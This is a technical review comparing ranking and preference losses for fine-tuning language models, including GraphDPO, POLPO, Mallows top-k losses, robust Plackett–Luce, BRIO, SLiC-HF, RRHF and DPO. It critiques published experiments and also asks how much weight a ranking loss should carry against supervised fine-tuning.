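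The experiments do show that inventing an order for ties is harmful. The PRO baseline was a version of GraphDPO that used a strict list instead of groups, so it had to rank right answers against other right answers. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment on GSM8K with two samples per prompt. If one answer is right and the other wrong, both methods reduce to the DPO loss. They differ only when both answers are right or both are wrong, in which case GraphDPO ignores the pair and PRO still orders it. Since the model began with an accuracy of 80.89%, at least two thirds of pairs should be ties of this kind. GraphDPO reached 88.78% and PRO 86.7%. With eight samples, the gap was 3.7 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but GraphDPO did better at every sample size.

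Something other than leaving ties unordered must explain GraphDPO's lead over the other methods. Liu and colleagues describe LiPO as requiring a strict list, but LiPO as originally defined also ignores ties, because it gives no weight to a pair with equal labels. GRPO in effect trains on the same two groups as GraphDPO, yet it scored almost seven points lower on GSM8K. The form of the loss evidently matters a great deal even when the ordering is the same.

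Response length may also have affected the results. The untrained model solved only 32.8% of the MATH-500 problems, which is very low for a reasoning model. The limit of 2,000 tokens per response is a likely cause, since such models often write much longer solutions. If so, each method partly taught the model to finish sooner, and some losses may do this better than others.

APPS is the only one of the three benchmarks with more than two groups, because Liu and colleagues ranked programs by the share of tests they passed. Before training, only 17.8% of APPS prompts produced three or more groups, and 53% produced a single group, which gives no training signal. Liu and colleagues report that GraphDPO improved on the untrained model by 16.8 points on prompts with two groups, 25.9 with three and 36.2 with four or more. They attribute the larger gains to the richer graph.

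This seems unlikely given the numbers of prompts. About 212 of the 329 prompts counted as having two groups must have only one, meaning the model's programs all did equally well or equally badly. Only 13 prompts have four or more groups. The model also sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on prompts with several groups, so any method would have more room to improve on them. The paper doesn't break down the other methods' gains in the same way.

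### Orderings that ranked groups cannot express

Suppose program P passes the first two of three tests, Q passes only the third, and R passes only the first. P is better than R because it passes the test R passes and one more. Q can't be ranked against either, because it passes a test that they both fail and fails one that they both pass.

Ranked groups cannot place P above R while leaving Q unordered against both. Leaving Q unordered would require putting all three programs in one group, which loses the one true comparison, P over R. Keeping P above R means ranking Q against at least one of them. GraphDPO ranks programs by the share of tests they pass, which gives P ≻ {Q, R} and so adds a judgement that P is better than Q.

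Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid grouping. Their method, POLPO, orders two responses only if one passes every test the other passes and at least one more, a rule known as Pareto dominance. The loss comes from the total Plackett–Luce probability of all the full rankings consistent with those comparisons:

POLPO loss = −log Σ P(ranking), summing over every full ranking that the partial ordering allows

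Three rankings put P above R: P ≻ Q ≻ R, P ≻ R ≻ Q and Q ≻ P ≻ R. Their probabilities add up to exp(s_P) / [exp(s_P) + exp(s_R)], so the loss doesn't depend on Q and equals the DPO loss for P and R. Four rankings fit A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E}. Their combined probability is 0.030, which gives a loss of 3.51.

Eight responses can be ranked in up to 40,320 ways, but an algorithm that works through the 256 subsets of responses computes the sum exactly. In the coding experiments, replacing GRPO's loss with this one added less than 0.1% to training time.

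Yamashita and colleagues first tried POLPO on an artificial task in which a small model fills in a three-branch program. The program should print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. When the numbers were 3 and 11, GRPO, rewarded by the share of tests passed, produced programs that passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33, the only input that requires "FizzBuzz". A program that gets 33 right and several other inputs wrong ranks low by number of tests passed. Under Pareto dominance, it is incomparable to programs that fail on 33, so it does not rank below them. In all five runs, POLPO reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program.

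They then compared several methods on language models, with eight new responses per prompt. MBPP has short Python problems, each with three tests. IFM5 and MulDimIF test whether a response satisfies several instructions at once. The table shows the percentage of responses that pass every check, averaged over three runs, or from a single run for APPS.

| Method | Ordering | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
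|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Share of checks passed | 42.47 | 66.60 | 23.30 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
| DPO, all ordered pairs | Pareto | 39.73 | 66.27 | 21.70 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| GraphDPO | Pareto | 41.27 | 65.87 | 21.80 | 59.6 | 89.7 |
| POLPO | Pareto | 44.73 | 67.93 | 25.90 | 61.3 | 90.1 |
| POLPO | Groups by tests passed | 42.00 | 67.40 | – | – | – |

DPO, GraphDPO and the main version of POLPO all learned from the same ordering, so differences between them come from the loss. POLPO scored highest each time, by up to five points. GraphDPO scored below GRPO on all three coding tests, although it had beaten GRPO by four points on APPS in its developers' experiments. The two sets of experiments used different models and settings, and Yamashita and colleagues applied GraphDPO to Pareto orderings, which its developers had never tried. Even so, GraphDPO's advantage on coding doesn't seem to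 carry over easily to new settings.

The two versions of POLPO use the same loss and differ only in how they order responses, so comparing them is one of the fairest comparisons available. Pareto dominance beat grouping by 2.7 points on the smaller model. On the larger model it led by only 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs, although the average share of tests passed rose by 3.6 points.

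It is surprising that the ordering made any difference on MBPP. With three tests, a program that passes all of them dominates every program that doesn't, and a program that passes any test dominates one that passes none. The two orderings therefore disagree only when one program passes two tests and another passes only the third. Such pairs are probably rare among eight attempts at a short problem, and dropping them seems unlikely to account for a gain of almost three points. APPS would have been a better benchmark for this comparison because its problems often have more tests, but Yamashita and colleagues report the grouped version only for MBPP and the artificial task.

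Pareto dominance can also leave a prompt with no ordered pairs, and therefore no training signal. This happens when each response passes a check that the others fail. It becomes more likely as the number of checks grows, because two responses are incomparable if the otherwise better one fails even a single check that the other passes.

### Top-k rankings

Summing over the allowed orders is easy for a top-k ranking because the probabilities of all the ways to arrange the lower places add up to one, so only the first k factors of the Plackett–Luce formula remain. For A ≻ B ≻ {C, D, E}, these two factors contribute losses of 1.82 and 1.24, a total of 3.07. This is one of two top-k losses that Tang and Feng propose.

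The other comes from the Mallows model, which supposes that there is one central ranking and that other rankings become less probable the further they are from it. For n responses, Tang and Feng's version of the loss is:

Mallows loss = w(x) · [Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ (n − i) · σ(s(yᵢ₊₁) − s(yᵢ)) + Σⱼ₌ₖ₊₁ⁿ σ(s(yⱼ) − s(yₖ))]

The weight w(x) is larger for prompts on which preferences should vary less. The first sum compares neighbouring responses in the top k, with more weight on the higher ranks, and the second compares the kth response with everything below it. For A ≻ B ≻ {C, D, E}, the bracket comes to 3.72, of which 2.39 comes from comparing A with B.

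The Mallows loss treats apparent labelling errors very differently from DPO. If the response labelled better scores 5 below the one labelled worse, DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.99. The corresponding weight in the Mallows loss is 0.007 before the other factors, so the pair has almost no effect. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but the model also learns little from its worst mistakes.

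Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Mallows loss on five responses per prompt, ranked by a reward model. The table shows how results changed with k. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical prompts. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| k | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.17% | 39.19% | 36.3% |
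| 2 | 53.01% | 41.95% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 52.59% | 41.05% | 37.7% |
| 4 (a full ranking) | 51.08% | 39.92% | 37.4% |

Tang and Feng suggest that k = 2 works best because responses lower in the ranking are harder to tell apart, but the evidence that k = 2 is best is thin. The AlpacaEval win rates have a standard error of about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest. On the length-controlled figures, which have standard errors below 0.3, k = 2 scores two points higher than a full ranking. But those errors reflect only sampling in the evaluation, not variation between training runs, and on Arena-Hard the best value was k = 3. The safest conclusion is that the ranks below second place made little difference.

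Tang and Feng also split each top-2 ranking into the seven pairs it implies and trained with DPO on all of them. The length-controlled win rate was 33.02%, compared with 41.24% for DPO on one pair per prompt. Training with the Plackett–Luce loss on the same top-2 rankings gave 40.12%, so the rankings themselves did not cause the drop. The model may have overfit, as InstructGPT's reward model did when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together.

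This result conflicts with that of Zhao and colleagues, who gained about 11 points on Mistral-7B by training with DPO on all pairs instead of one. Both groups ranked responses with a reward model, so the difference probably lies in the training settings or in which pairs they used. The success of DPO on all pairs seems to depend heavily on the setup, so even if a ranking method beats it, pairs aren't necessarily inferior.

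Length accounts for part of the gains from top-k training too. With k = 2, the Mallows loss beat DPO trained on single pairs by almost 13 points in raw win rate, but by only 0.7 points after length control. SimPO, which also trains on single pairs, beat both with a length-controlled win rate of 44.15%.

Top-k losses have a stronger justification when the model's task is ranking, as in search or recommendation. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, point out that users mostly look at the top results and that feedback on items near the bottom is often imprecise. They extend the Plackett–Luce version of DPO to top-k rankings, choose k separately for each query, and report that the method needs less data and copes well with noise. The concern about imprecise feedback also applies to candidate responses, but the argument about users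 does not, because a chatbot user normally sees one answer and the lower-ranked candidates matter only as training data.

### Keeping the full ranking and allowing for errors

Wu, Qian and Liu's robust version of the Plackett–Luce loss is the main alternative to dropping doubtful pairs. It keeps the full ranking but gives a weight of ρ to the worst case, the reverse of the model's own order:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · loss of the observed ranking + ρ · loss of the worst ranking

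With ρ = 0.05, the loss for A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E rises from 4.57 to 4.63. Making the reversed order more probable means raising low scores and lowering high ones, so the correction tends to bring all the scores closer together, much as a tie loss does for one pair. With only two responses, the loss is lowest when the model gives the observed order a probability of 1 − ρ.

This correction treats doubtful and clear judgements alike, whereas a partial ordering distinguishes between them. It would make the model a little less sure that B is better than C, which is sensible, but also a little less sure that A is better than D.

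Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback by corrupting the training rankings, either swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores or moving a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows Kendall's τ between the trained Qwen3-8B model's ranking and the clean ranking on new prompts. τ is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

| Change to the training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
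|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped, 40% of prompts | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Closest pair swapped, every prompt | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response first, 40% of prompts | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response first, every prompt | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The correction helped slightly in most of the corrupted conditions. It helped more when every top response was wrong, though no method worked well in that condition. Its benefit also depends on ρ, and with ρ = 0.10 the robust loss did worse than the ordinary loss in all five conditions.

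The ordinary Plackett–Luce results are more informative about partial orderings. Swapping the closest pair in every training ranking is about the worst a judge could do on close calls. Yet τ fell only from 0.362 to 0.322, meaning that the model agreed with the clean ranking on about 66% of pairs instead of 68%. Putting a wrong response first in every ranking reduced agreement to 55%. Some of the closest pairs may have been tied, so that swapping them changed nothing important. Even so, the result suggests that errors on close pairs do limited harm, and that a developer with a fixed budget should check the top of each ranking first.

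In a second experiment, the model generated its own responses and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained model's answer beat the preferred response in the dataset. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Responses per prompt | Ordinary loss | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 23.8% | 28.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes longer lists more reliable, but it also helped pairs. With the correction, going from two responses to four added only 1.2 points. The figure for four responses was 24.2% with ρ = 0.02, so chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

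### What a fair test would hold fixed

Most of these experiments changed the ordering and the loss at the same time. Tang and Feng kept the loss fixed while varying k, and Yamashita and colleagues did the same for Pareto and grouped orderings, but neither experiment isolated the close pairs. A direct test would need one set of candidates per prompt and one judge, who would rank them fully and mark each pair as clear or close. The clear pairs would be the same in every version of the training data, and only the close pairs would change:

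- the judge's order
- a random order
- no order
- a recorded tie

POLPO's loss would suit the first three versions because it becomes the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss when the ranking is full. Training on recorded ties requires a loss that includes a tie as an outcome, so a fair comparison would also require a version of that loss with the ties left out.

Each version must also get the same amount of training. A full ranking usually produces a larger loss than a partial one, which can act like a higher learning rate, so the experimenter should tune the learning rate and β separately for each version. The weight on any SFT loss should be the same for every version. The evaluation should use human raters, a correctness check, or at least a different judge from the one that ranked the training data.

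Such a test would also need more runs than usual. In the MBPP experiments, the standard deviation between runs on the smaller model was often around 1.5 points. With that much variation, a test needs about nine runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual significance level, and about 35 to detect a one-point difference. Yamashita and colleagues trained each of their language models at most three times.

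## How much weight should a ranking loss have against supervised fine-tuning?

The best published weights for a ranking loss run from 0.01 to 100, relative to an SFT loss with a weight of 1. A developer who copies the wrong one could end up with a model that has barely learned the ranking, or one that can no longer write. The usual combined objective is:

combined loss = SFT loss + α · ranking loss

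The SFT target may be a human answer, a reference text or the best-ranked candidate. Some papers put the weight on the SFT loss instead, which amounts to using 1/α.

### Why developers combine the two losses

A ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores. In the entailment example, D scores −0.9 and the human answer A scores −1.4, although A should rank higher. Training could fix this by raising A to −0.8, or by lowering A to −3.0 and D to −3.1. The hinge loss is zero either way, but in the second case the mean probability of A's tokens falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the model would rarely write anything like A.

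Lowering a response's score is also easier than raising it, because a log-probability can't go above zero but can fall without limit. The model could lower D's score by 0.6 by making one of its 30 tokens about 66 million times less probable. Any good response that needs the same token at the same point would then become almost impossible too.

SFT keeps the target probable, but it also trains the model to reproduce whatever the target contains. In the news data that Liu and colleagues used for BRIO, 331 of the 11,490 test references include the phrase "click here", left over from web pages. BART, trained on such references, wrote the phrase in 96 of its test summaries. BRIO never wrote it, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely had high ROUGE scores and so ranked low.

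### Gradients for a misranked pair and a correctly ranked one

Suppose A is the SFT target and has 20 tokens, while D has 30. With the length-normalised score and the hinge loss, the gradient for the misranked pair A and D is:

gradient = −(1 + α/20) ∇log p(A) + (α/30) ∇log p(D)

The model already ranks A above E, so the hinge loss for that pair is zero and only the SFT part remains:

gradient = −∇log p(A)

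Training moves against the gradient, and the table shows the resulting push on each response's total log-probability. The last row treats the entailment scores as log-ratio scores.

| Loss | Push on A (pair A, D) | Push on D | Push on A (pair A, E) | Push on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Hinge loss alone, α = 1 | +0.05 | −0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT and hinge, α = 1 | +1.05 | −0.033 | +1 | 0 |
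| SFT and hinge, α = 100 | +6 | −3.3 | +1 | 0 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +0.062 | −0.062 | +0.045 | −0.045 |

With equal weights, SFT pushes A up 20 times as hard as the ranking loss does, because the SFT loss sums over tokens and the ranking score averages over them. If the SFT loss also averaged over tokens, as it does in much training software, the two losses would push A up equally hard.

### How a preferred response can become less probable

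Every row of the table pushes A up, yet A's probability can still fall, because all responses share the model's parameters. Let g_A and g_D be the gradients of the two total log-probabilities. Ignoring length, a small training step of size η on the ranking loss moves the parameters by η(g_A − g_D), and the log-probabilities change by about:

change in log p(A) = η(g_A·g_A − g_A·g_D)

change in log p(D) = η(g_A·g_D − g_D·g_D)

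The gap between them always widens. But if g_A·g_D is larger than g_A·g_A, A loses probability as well. This can happen when the two responses share much of their wording and D has the larger gradient. Suppose g_A·g_A is 4, g_D·g_D is 9 and g_A·g_D is 5. The changes, in units of η, are:

| Training step | A | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| Ranking A above D | −1 | −4 | +3 |
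| Both, equal weights | +3 | +1 | +2 |

Here SFT on A raises the probability of D more than that of A, and the ranking loss lowers both. A ranking weight between 1.25 and 4 would make A more likely and D less likely. Below 1.25, D's probability would also rise, and above 4, A's would also fall. These limits differ from pair to pair, so no single weight works for all of them, but the example suggests why an intermediate weight might give the best results.

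### BRIO's weight study

The most detailed evidence comes from BRIO. Liu and colleagues had BART generate 16 candidate summaries per article, giving 120 pairs. They summed the hinge loss over the pairs and used the article's reference summary as the SFT target. The table shows how the results on CNN and Daily Mail articles changed with the ranking weight.

| Ranking weight | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
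| 0 (BART) | 44.29 | 21.17 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 22.22 |
| 10 | 47.22 | 23.31 |
| 100 | 47.78 | 23.55 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 | 22.17 |
| Ranking loss only | 47.28 | 22.93 |

The last row is not comparable with the others because that model could no longer write summaries and only chose among those written by BART. Liu and colleagues explain that a model needs accurate predictions for individual tokens because it writes one token at a time, and that the SFT loss preserves this accuracy.

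Performance was not very sensitive to the weight of the ranking loss. Raising it from 10 to 100 added about half a point, and even at 1,000 the model was well ahead of BART. Higher weights also made training faster, and the best model appeared in less than one pass through the data.

However, this test used ROUGE both to rank the candidates and to score the results, which favours a high ranking weight. Lee and colleagues found that, on one measure, BRIO's summaries were much less faithful to the articles than BART's. The weight that gives the best ROUGE score may therefore be too high for someone who wants an accurate summary.

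### SLiC-HF: SFT as an anchor

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, put both losses on total log-probabilities:

SLiC-HF loss = max(0, δ − log p(better) + log p(worse)) − λ log p(target)

The margin δ is 1, so the ranking loss is zero only when the better response is at least 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. Neither loss term divides by length, so with λ = 1, a misranked pair raises the log-probability of the better response as strongly as an SFT example raises that of its target.

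SLiC-HF describes the SFT term as a way to keep the model close to its starting point, like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning but without a second copy of the model in memory. Earlier work on SLiC found that an explicit KL penalty performed about equally well.

The SLiC-HF experiments used T5-large to summarize Reddit posts, sampling eight candidates per post. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on human preferences, compared the candidates in a knockout tournament. The same model also judged the results, so the win rates below may be inflated.

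| Training | Average words | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further SFT on responses people preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| Ranking loss, with SFT on references | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| Ranking loss, with SFT on the best of eight | 37.5 | 85.51% |

The ranking loss improved on SFT on the best sample by about 20 points. Human raters agreed, choosing the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four for 73% of 100 posts, compared with 5% for further SFT. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, but raters also preferred them to others of similar length.

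The choice of SFT target hardly mattered when SFT was combined with the ranking loss, although SFT alone worked far better on the best of eight responses than on the references. This fits the idea that the SFT term mainly keeps the model from changing too much, while the improvement comes from the ranking loss.

The supervised fine-tuning loss did not always constrain the model enough. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, their model's summaries kept getting longer without leveling off, even though the ranking loss fell as expected. They had to use the ranking model to decide when to stop training. They suspect this happened because the training text was unlike the model's own.

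### RRHF: equal weights

In RRHF, Yuan and colleagues add the hinge loss to an SFT loss on the highest-scoring response and give both a weight of 1. They also tried ranking weights of 10 and 100, following BRIO, and report worse results but give no figures.

Removing the ranking loss lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Three runs of a similar setup ranged from −1.01 to −1.05, so the drop is probably real. Alpaca had a reward of −1.18 before training, so SFT on the best response added 0.04 and the ranking loss added another 0.11. SFT may have added little because four of the six candidates came from Alpaca itself, so the best response often already had a high probability under the model.

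An SFT term also can't protect a model from a bad target. RRHF with fresh samples still included SFT, but the target was whichever response the reward model scored highest, and the model ended up giving friendly, meaningless replies. Yuan and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a separate language model, fell from 63.8 to 19.8. The reward fell from 0.34 to −0.86, still higher than the −1.03 of ordinary RRHF.

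### PRO without SFT

Song and colleagues removed the SFT loss, the reward-based temperatures, or both from PRO. The table gives BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, followed by the average reward.

| Training data | PRO | Without SFT | Without temperatures | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 21.54 / 55.35 | 9.85 / 53.25 | 21.41 / 55.04 | 5.14 / 46.17 |
| Lists of 3, with Alpaca | 22.11 / 58.72 | 18.29 / 59.71 | 21.34 / 58.40 | 2.05 / 32.33 |
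| Lists of 3, with ChatGPT | 23.07 / 67.97 | 21.84 / 67.84 | 22.98 / 68.40 | 6.25 / 43.16 |

With human pairs, removing SFT cut BLEU by more than half, leaving it below the 13.13 that LLaMA scored before any fine-tuning. The reward fell by only 2.1 points, so a developer who watched only the reward could have missed most of the damage. On harmlessness prompts, the reward rose from 62.96 to 67.20 while BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94.

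With lists of three, removing the SFT term did much less harm unless the temperatures were also removed. Song and colleagues explain that SFT has a similar effect to the temperatures, because it gives the best response more weight.

Another reason, suggested by the formula, is that PRO's temperatures partly serve the purpose of SFT by raising the probability of the preferred response itself. PRO multiplies the preferred response's score by the largest reward gap in the contrast, so in the earlier example the upward push on B is 1.78, while the downward pushes on C, D and E total only 0.41. Without temperatures, the upward and downward pushes would be equal.

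This can't happen with a single pair, because there is only one gap and both scores get the same multiplier. That matches the table, where removing SFT did the most harm with pairs. PRO therefore does more to keep good responses probable than its SFT weight (0.05 for pairs and 0.2 for lists of three) suggests.

### RESCUE: a low weight and low-scoring human answers

RESCUE is at the other end of the range, with the highest accuracy at a ranking weight between 0.01 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues describe SFT as pivotal to the method. Their model, Llama-2-7b, was no better than chance on entailment before training, so it had to learn the task itself, which it could do directly from the human answers.

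Those answers also tended to score below the model answers, which gave the ranking loss many misranked pairs. A low weight keeps these pairs from dominating training.

Wang and colleagues had another remedy, which was to divide the log-probability of each model answer by its length raised to the power 0.85. This divisor is smaller than the length itself, and log-probabilities are negative, so the score falls. If B, C, D and E all have 30 tokens, their scores change as follows.

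| Candidate | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| A (human, right) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| B (model, right) | −1.0 | −1.67 |
| C (model, right) | −1.2 | −2.00 |
| D (model, wrong) | −0.9 | −1.50 |
| E (model, wrong) | −1.6 | −2.67 |

The human answer now scores highest without any training. For the hybrid ordering A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E}, the hinge loss falls from 1.5 to 0.67, and all of the remaining loss comes from D outscoring B and C.

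Removing the push of A over B and C seems sensible, since these are close calls. But the rescaling also hides a clear mistake, because D is wrong and its tokens are still more probable on average than A's. The SFT loss will raise A's probability, but the comparison between A and D will no longer lower D's. The adjustment also grows with length, so it penalises long model answers more than short ones.

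Wang and colleagues show that the rescaling brings the two score distributions closer together, but this doesn't show that it improves accuracy. A simpler remedy might be to leave the human answer out of the ranking loss, since SFT already raises its score. In their results, ranking the human answer above correct model answers made almost no difference to average accuracy.

RESCUE's experiment with several documents used no SFT, and the model could still answer questions afterwards. This seems to contradict BRIO, where training on the ranking loss alone destroyed the model's ability to write. The amount of training may explain the difference. With 1,000 questions, a batch size of 64 and one pass through the data, RESCUE's model had only about 16 updates. Its hinge loss also had no margin, so a pair added nothing to the loss once its order was right.

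### Why the best weights differ so much

BRIO's best weight of 100 is at least a thousand times RESCUE's. The weights multiply different quantities, however, so they are a poor measure of how strongly each method trained on the ranking.

The biggest difference between BRIO and RRHF is how their scores treat length. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, BRIO divides a summary's log-probability by its length squared. For a summary of 70 tokens, roughly the average there, the divisor is 4,900, so even with a weight of 100, one pair contributes a gradient of only about 0.02 on the summary's log-probability. RRHF divides by the length itself, so a 50-token reply with a weight of 1 also gets a gradient of 0.02.

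The next table compares the push from one misranked pair with that from SFT. Its lengths are rough estimates, and its last two columns cover both ways of computing the SFT loss because published formulas and code sometimes differ. BRIO also used a weight of 100 on XSum, a set of BBC articles with very short summaries, where it divided by length to the power 0.6.

| Method | Ranking weight | Tokens | Relative push, SFT summed | Relative push, SFT averaged |
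|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO, CNN and Daily Mail | 100 | 70 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| BRIO, XSum | 100 | 30 | 13 | 390 |
| RRHF | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| RESCUE | 0.01–0.1 | 20 | 0.0005–0.005 | 0.01–0.1 |

On this scale, the ranking loss is about equally strong in BRIO's main experiment and in RRHF. A weight of 100 in RRHF would make it about a hundred times as strong as in BRIO, which probably explains why Yuan and colleagues got worse results when they tried it.

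XSum is still an outlier, and the margins may partly explain why. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, BRIO's margin requires two 70-token summaries next to each other in the ranking to differ by 4.9 in total log-probability. The best of the 16 candidates must lead the worst by over 70, which is hard to achieve, so many pairs keep contributing to the gradient throughout training. On XSum, the margin between neighbours is only about 0.8, so each pair can stop contributing much sooner, although its gradient is much larger until then.

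BRIO sums the ranking loss over 120 pairs per article and RRHF sums it over 15 pairs per prompt, whereas RESCUE averages it. RESCUE's ranking loss is therefore even weaker than it appears in the table, so scaling can't explain why its best weight is so low.

The starting model is a more likely explanation. BART had already gone through SFT on the same news references, so it had little left to learn from further SFT, and the ranking loss could dominate without much harm. Llama-2-7b still had to learn entailment from the SFT loss. In RESCUE, unlike in BRIO, the SFT targets were also among the ranked candidates, so part of the ranking loss repeated what SFT was already doing.

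A ranking loss's weight is only meaningful together with the score, the margin, the number of pairs and the starting model. A developer would do better to measure the size of both losses' gradients at the start of training than to copy a weight from a different method.

### Should DPO have an SFT term?

Standard DPO has no SFT term, and it is known that training with it can lower the probability of the preferred response. The reference model does not prevent this. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratio scores, so it stays the same if both responses lose probability by the same factor.

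An SFT term can stop A's probability from falling, and it may not need much weight. With the gradients from the earlier example and β = 0.1, a weight of about 0.0125 is enough for a summed SFT loss, or 0.25 if the loss is averaged over A's 20 tokens. The example is only illustrative, but it suggests that a summed loss with a weight of 1 could easily have far more influence than the DPO loss.

There is also a theoretical reason for the term. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the reward can be rearranged to give the SFT loss on a preferred response w:

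−log p(w | x) = [β log Z(x) − r(x, w)] / β − log p_ref(w | x)

The last term doesn't change during training. β log Z(x) is the highest value any model could reach under the reward r, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Minimising the SFT loss therefore favours rewards under which no model could do much better than w.

Suppose two reward functions both put A one point above D, but the second also gives a very high reward to a strange response that nobody has judged. DPO assigns both the same loss because it depends only on the difference between A and D. The SFT term favours the first because the strange response makes Z(x) larger in the second. The SFT term therefore makes training pessimistic about responses that are missing from the data.

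That pessimism is a mistake when better responses exist. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, imitating responses from weaker models made Llama-3.2-3B worse, while DPO made it slightly better. In their toy experiment, DPO led the model to write far more headings than the preferred answers had, so those answers almost certainly became less probable. An SFT term would have limited this growth in headings, but it would also have pulled Llama-3.2-3B towards the weaker models' answers.

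Results are less favourable to SFT terms in a retest of several older methods by Tang and Feng, who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with many preference losses on the same prompts. CPO and ORPO, like RRHF and SLiC-HF, add a preference loss to SFT, while IPO and KTO are related to DPO and have no SFT term. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1-mini judged the model's answer better than the preferred response in UltraFeedback.

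| Method | SFT term | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.76% | 23.6% | 42.51% |
| RRHF | yes | 31.04% | 27.1% | 44.28% |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 31.04% | 26.9% | 44.09% |
| CPO | yes | 32.25% | 31.3% | 58.71% |
| ORPO | yes | 35.01% | 27.5% | 51.68% |
| KTO | no | 32.55% | 25.8% | 53.33% |
| IPO | no | 37.95% | 31.0% | 58.44% |
| DPO | no | 41.24% | 32.6% | 62.36% |

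DPO, which has no SFT term, beats all four methods that have one on every test. On UltraFeedback, RRHF and SLiC-HF are barely distinguishable from the untrained model. But KTO has no SFT term either, and it does worse than ORPO on two of the three tests. The four methods with an SFT term also lack a reference model, so the table can't isolate the effect of SFT.

RRHF and SLiC-HF have identical AlpacaEval results, down to the standard errors. This may be a copying error, but their results on the other two tests are almost the same, so the two models may have been very similar. That could happen if SFT dominated both losses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already follow instructions well, and SFT on the best of several ordinary responses would have changed it little. A fairer test would add an SFT term to DPO and vary only its weight.

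### Anchoring to a verified solution

GraphDPO has another way of using a response that is known to be good. Liu and colleagues add a verified solution to the graph above every sampled response that is worse than it:

anchoring loss = −log [exp(s_verified) / (exp(s_verified) + Σ exp(sⱼ))], summing over the worse samples j

GraphDPO uses a ranking loss, so the verified solution and the samples could still become less probable together. To limit this, it relies on a separate penalty for drifting from the reference model, but the penalty fades to zero during training. GraphDPO also draws new samples as it trains. If probability moves to bad responses, the model is likely to generate some of them, and the next comparisons can lower their probability. Methods that train on a fixed set of responses lack this correction, so they need SFT more.

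The weight on the anchoring loss starts at a quarter to a third of the number of samples (2 to 2.7 for eight samples), then declines to 1. The idea is that a weak model produces few correct answers early on, so the verified one matters more then. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Samples per prompt | Without anchor | With anchor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.78% | 91.81% | +3.03 |
| 4 | 92.04% | 92.12% | +0.08 |
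| 6 | 92.13% | 92.65% | +0.52 |
| 8 | 92.42% | 92.75% | +0.33 |

The anchor clearly helps with two samples, but with four or more the gain is no larger than the variation between runs. A likely reason is that the anchor lets GraphDPO learn from prompts with only wrong answers. Without it, GraphDPO treats those answers as tied and learns nothing from them. Such prompts become rarer with more samples. They should be more common on harder problems, and with eight samples the gain was larger on MATH-500 (1.47 points) and APPS (0.83) than on GSM8K.

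Plain SFT on verified solutions scored 8 points lower than GraphDPO without the anchor on GSM8K and 33 points lower on MATH-500. Verified solutions seem more useful here when ranked above the model's mistakes than when used as text to imitate, though GraphDPO's use of fresh samples also affects the comparison.

Liu and colleagues warn that they wrote the verified solutions in the model's reasoning format, which may have made the anchor more effective than ordinary human solutions would be. When they added the same solutions to PRO, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.3%, and they concluded that the anchor doesn't explain GraphDPO's advantage. But they ran that test with eight samples, where the anchor hardly helps GraphDPO either. Repeating it with two samples would show whether a strict ranking can also benefit from a verified answer.
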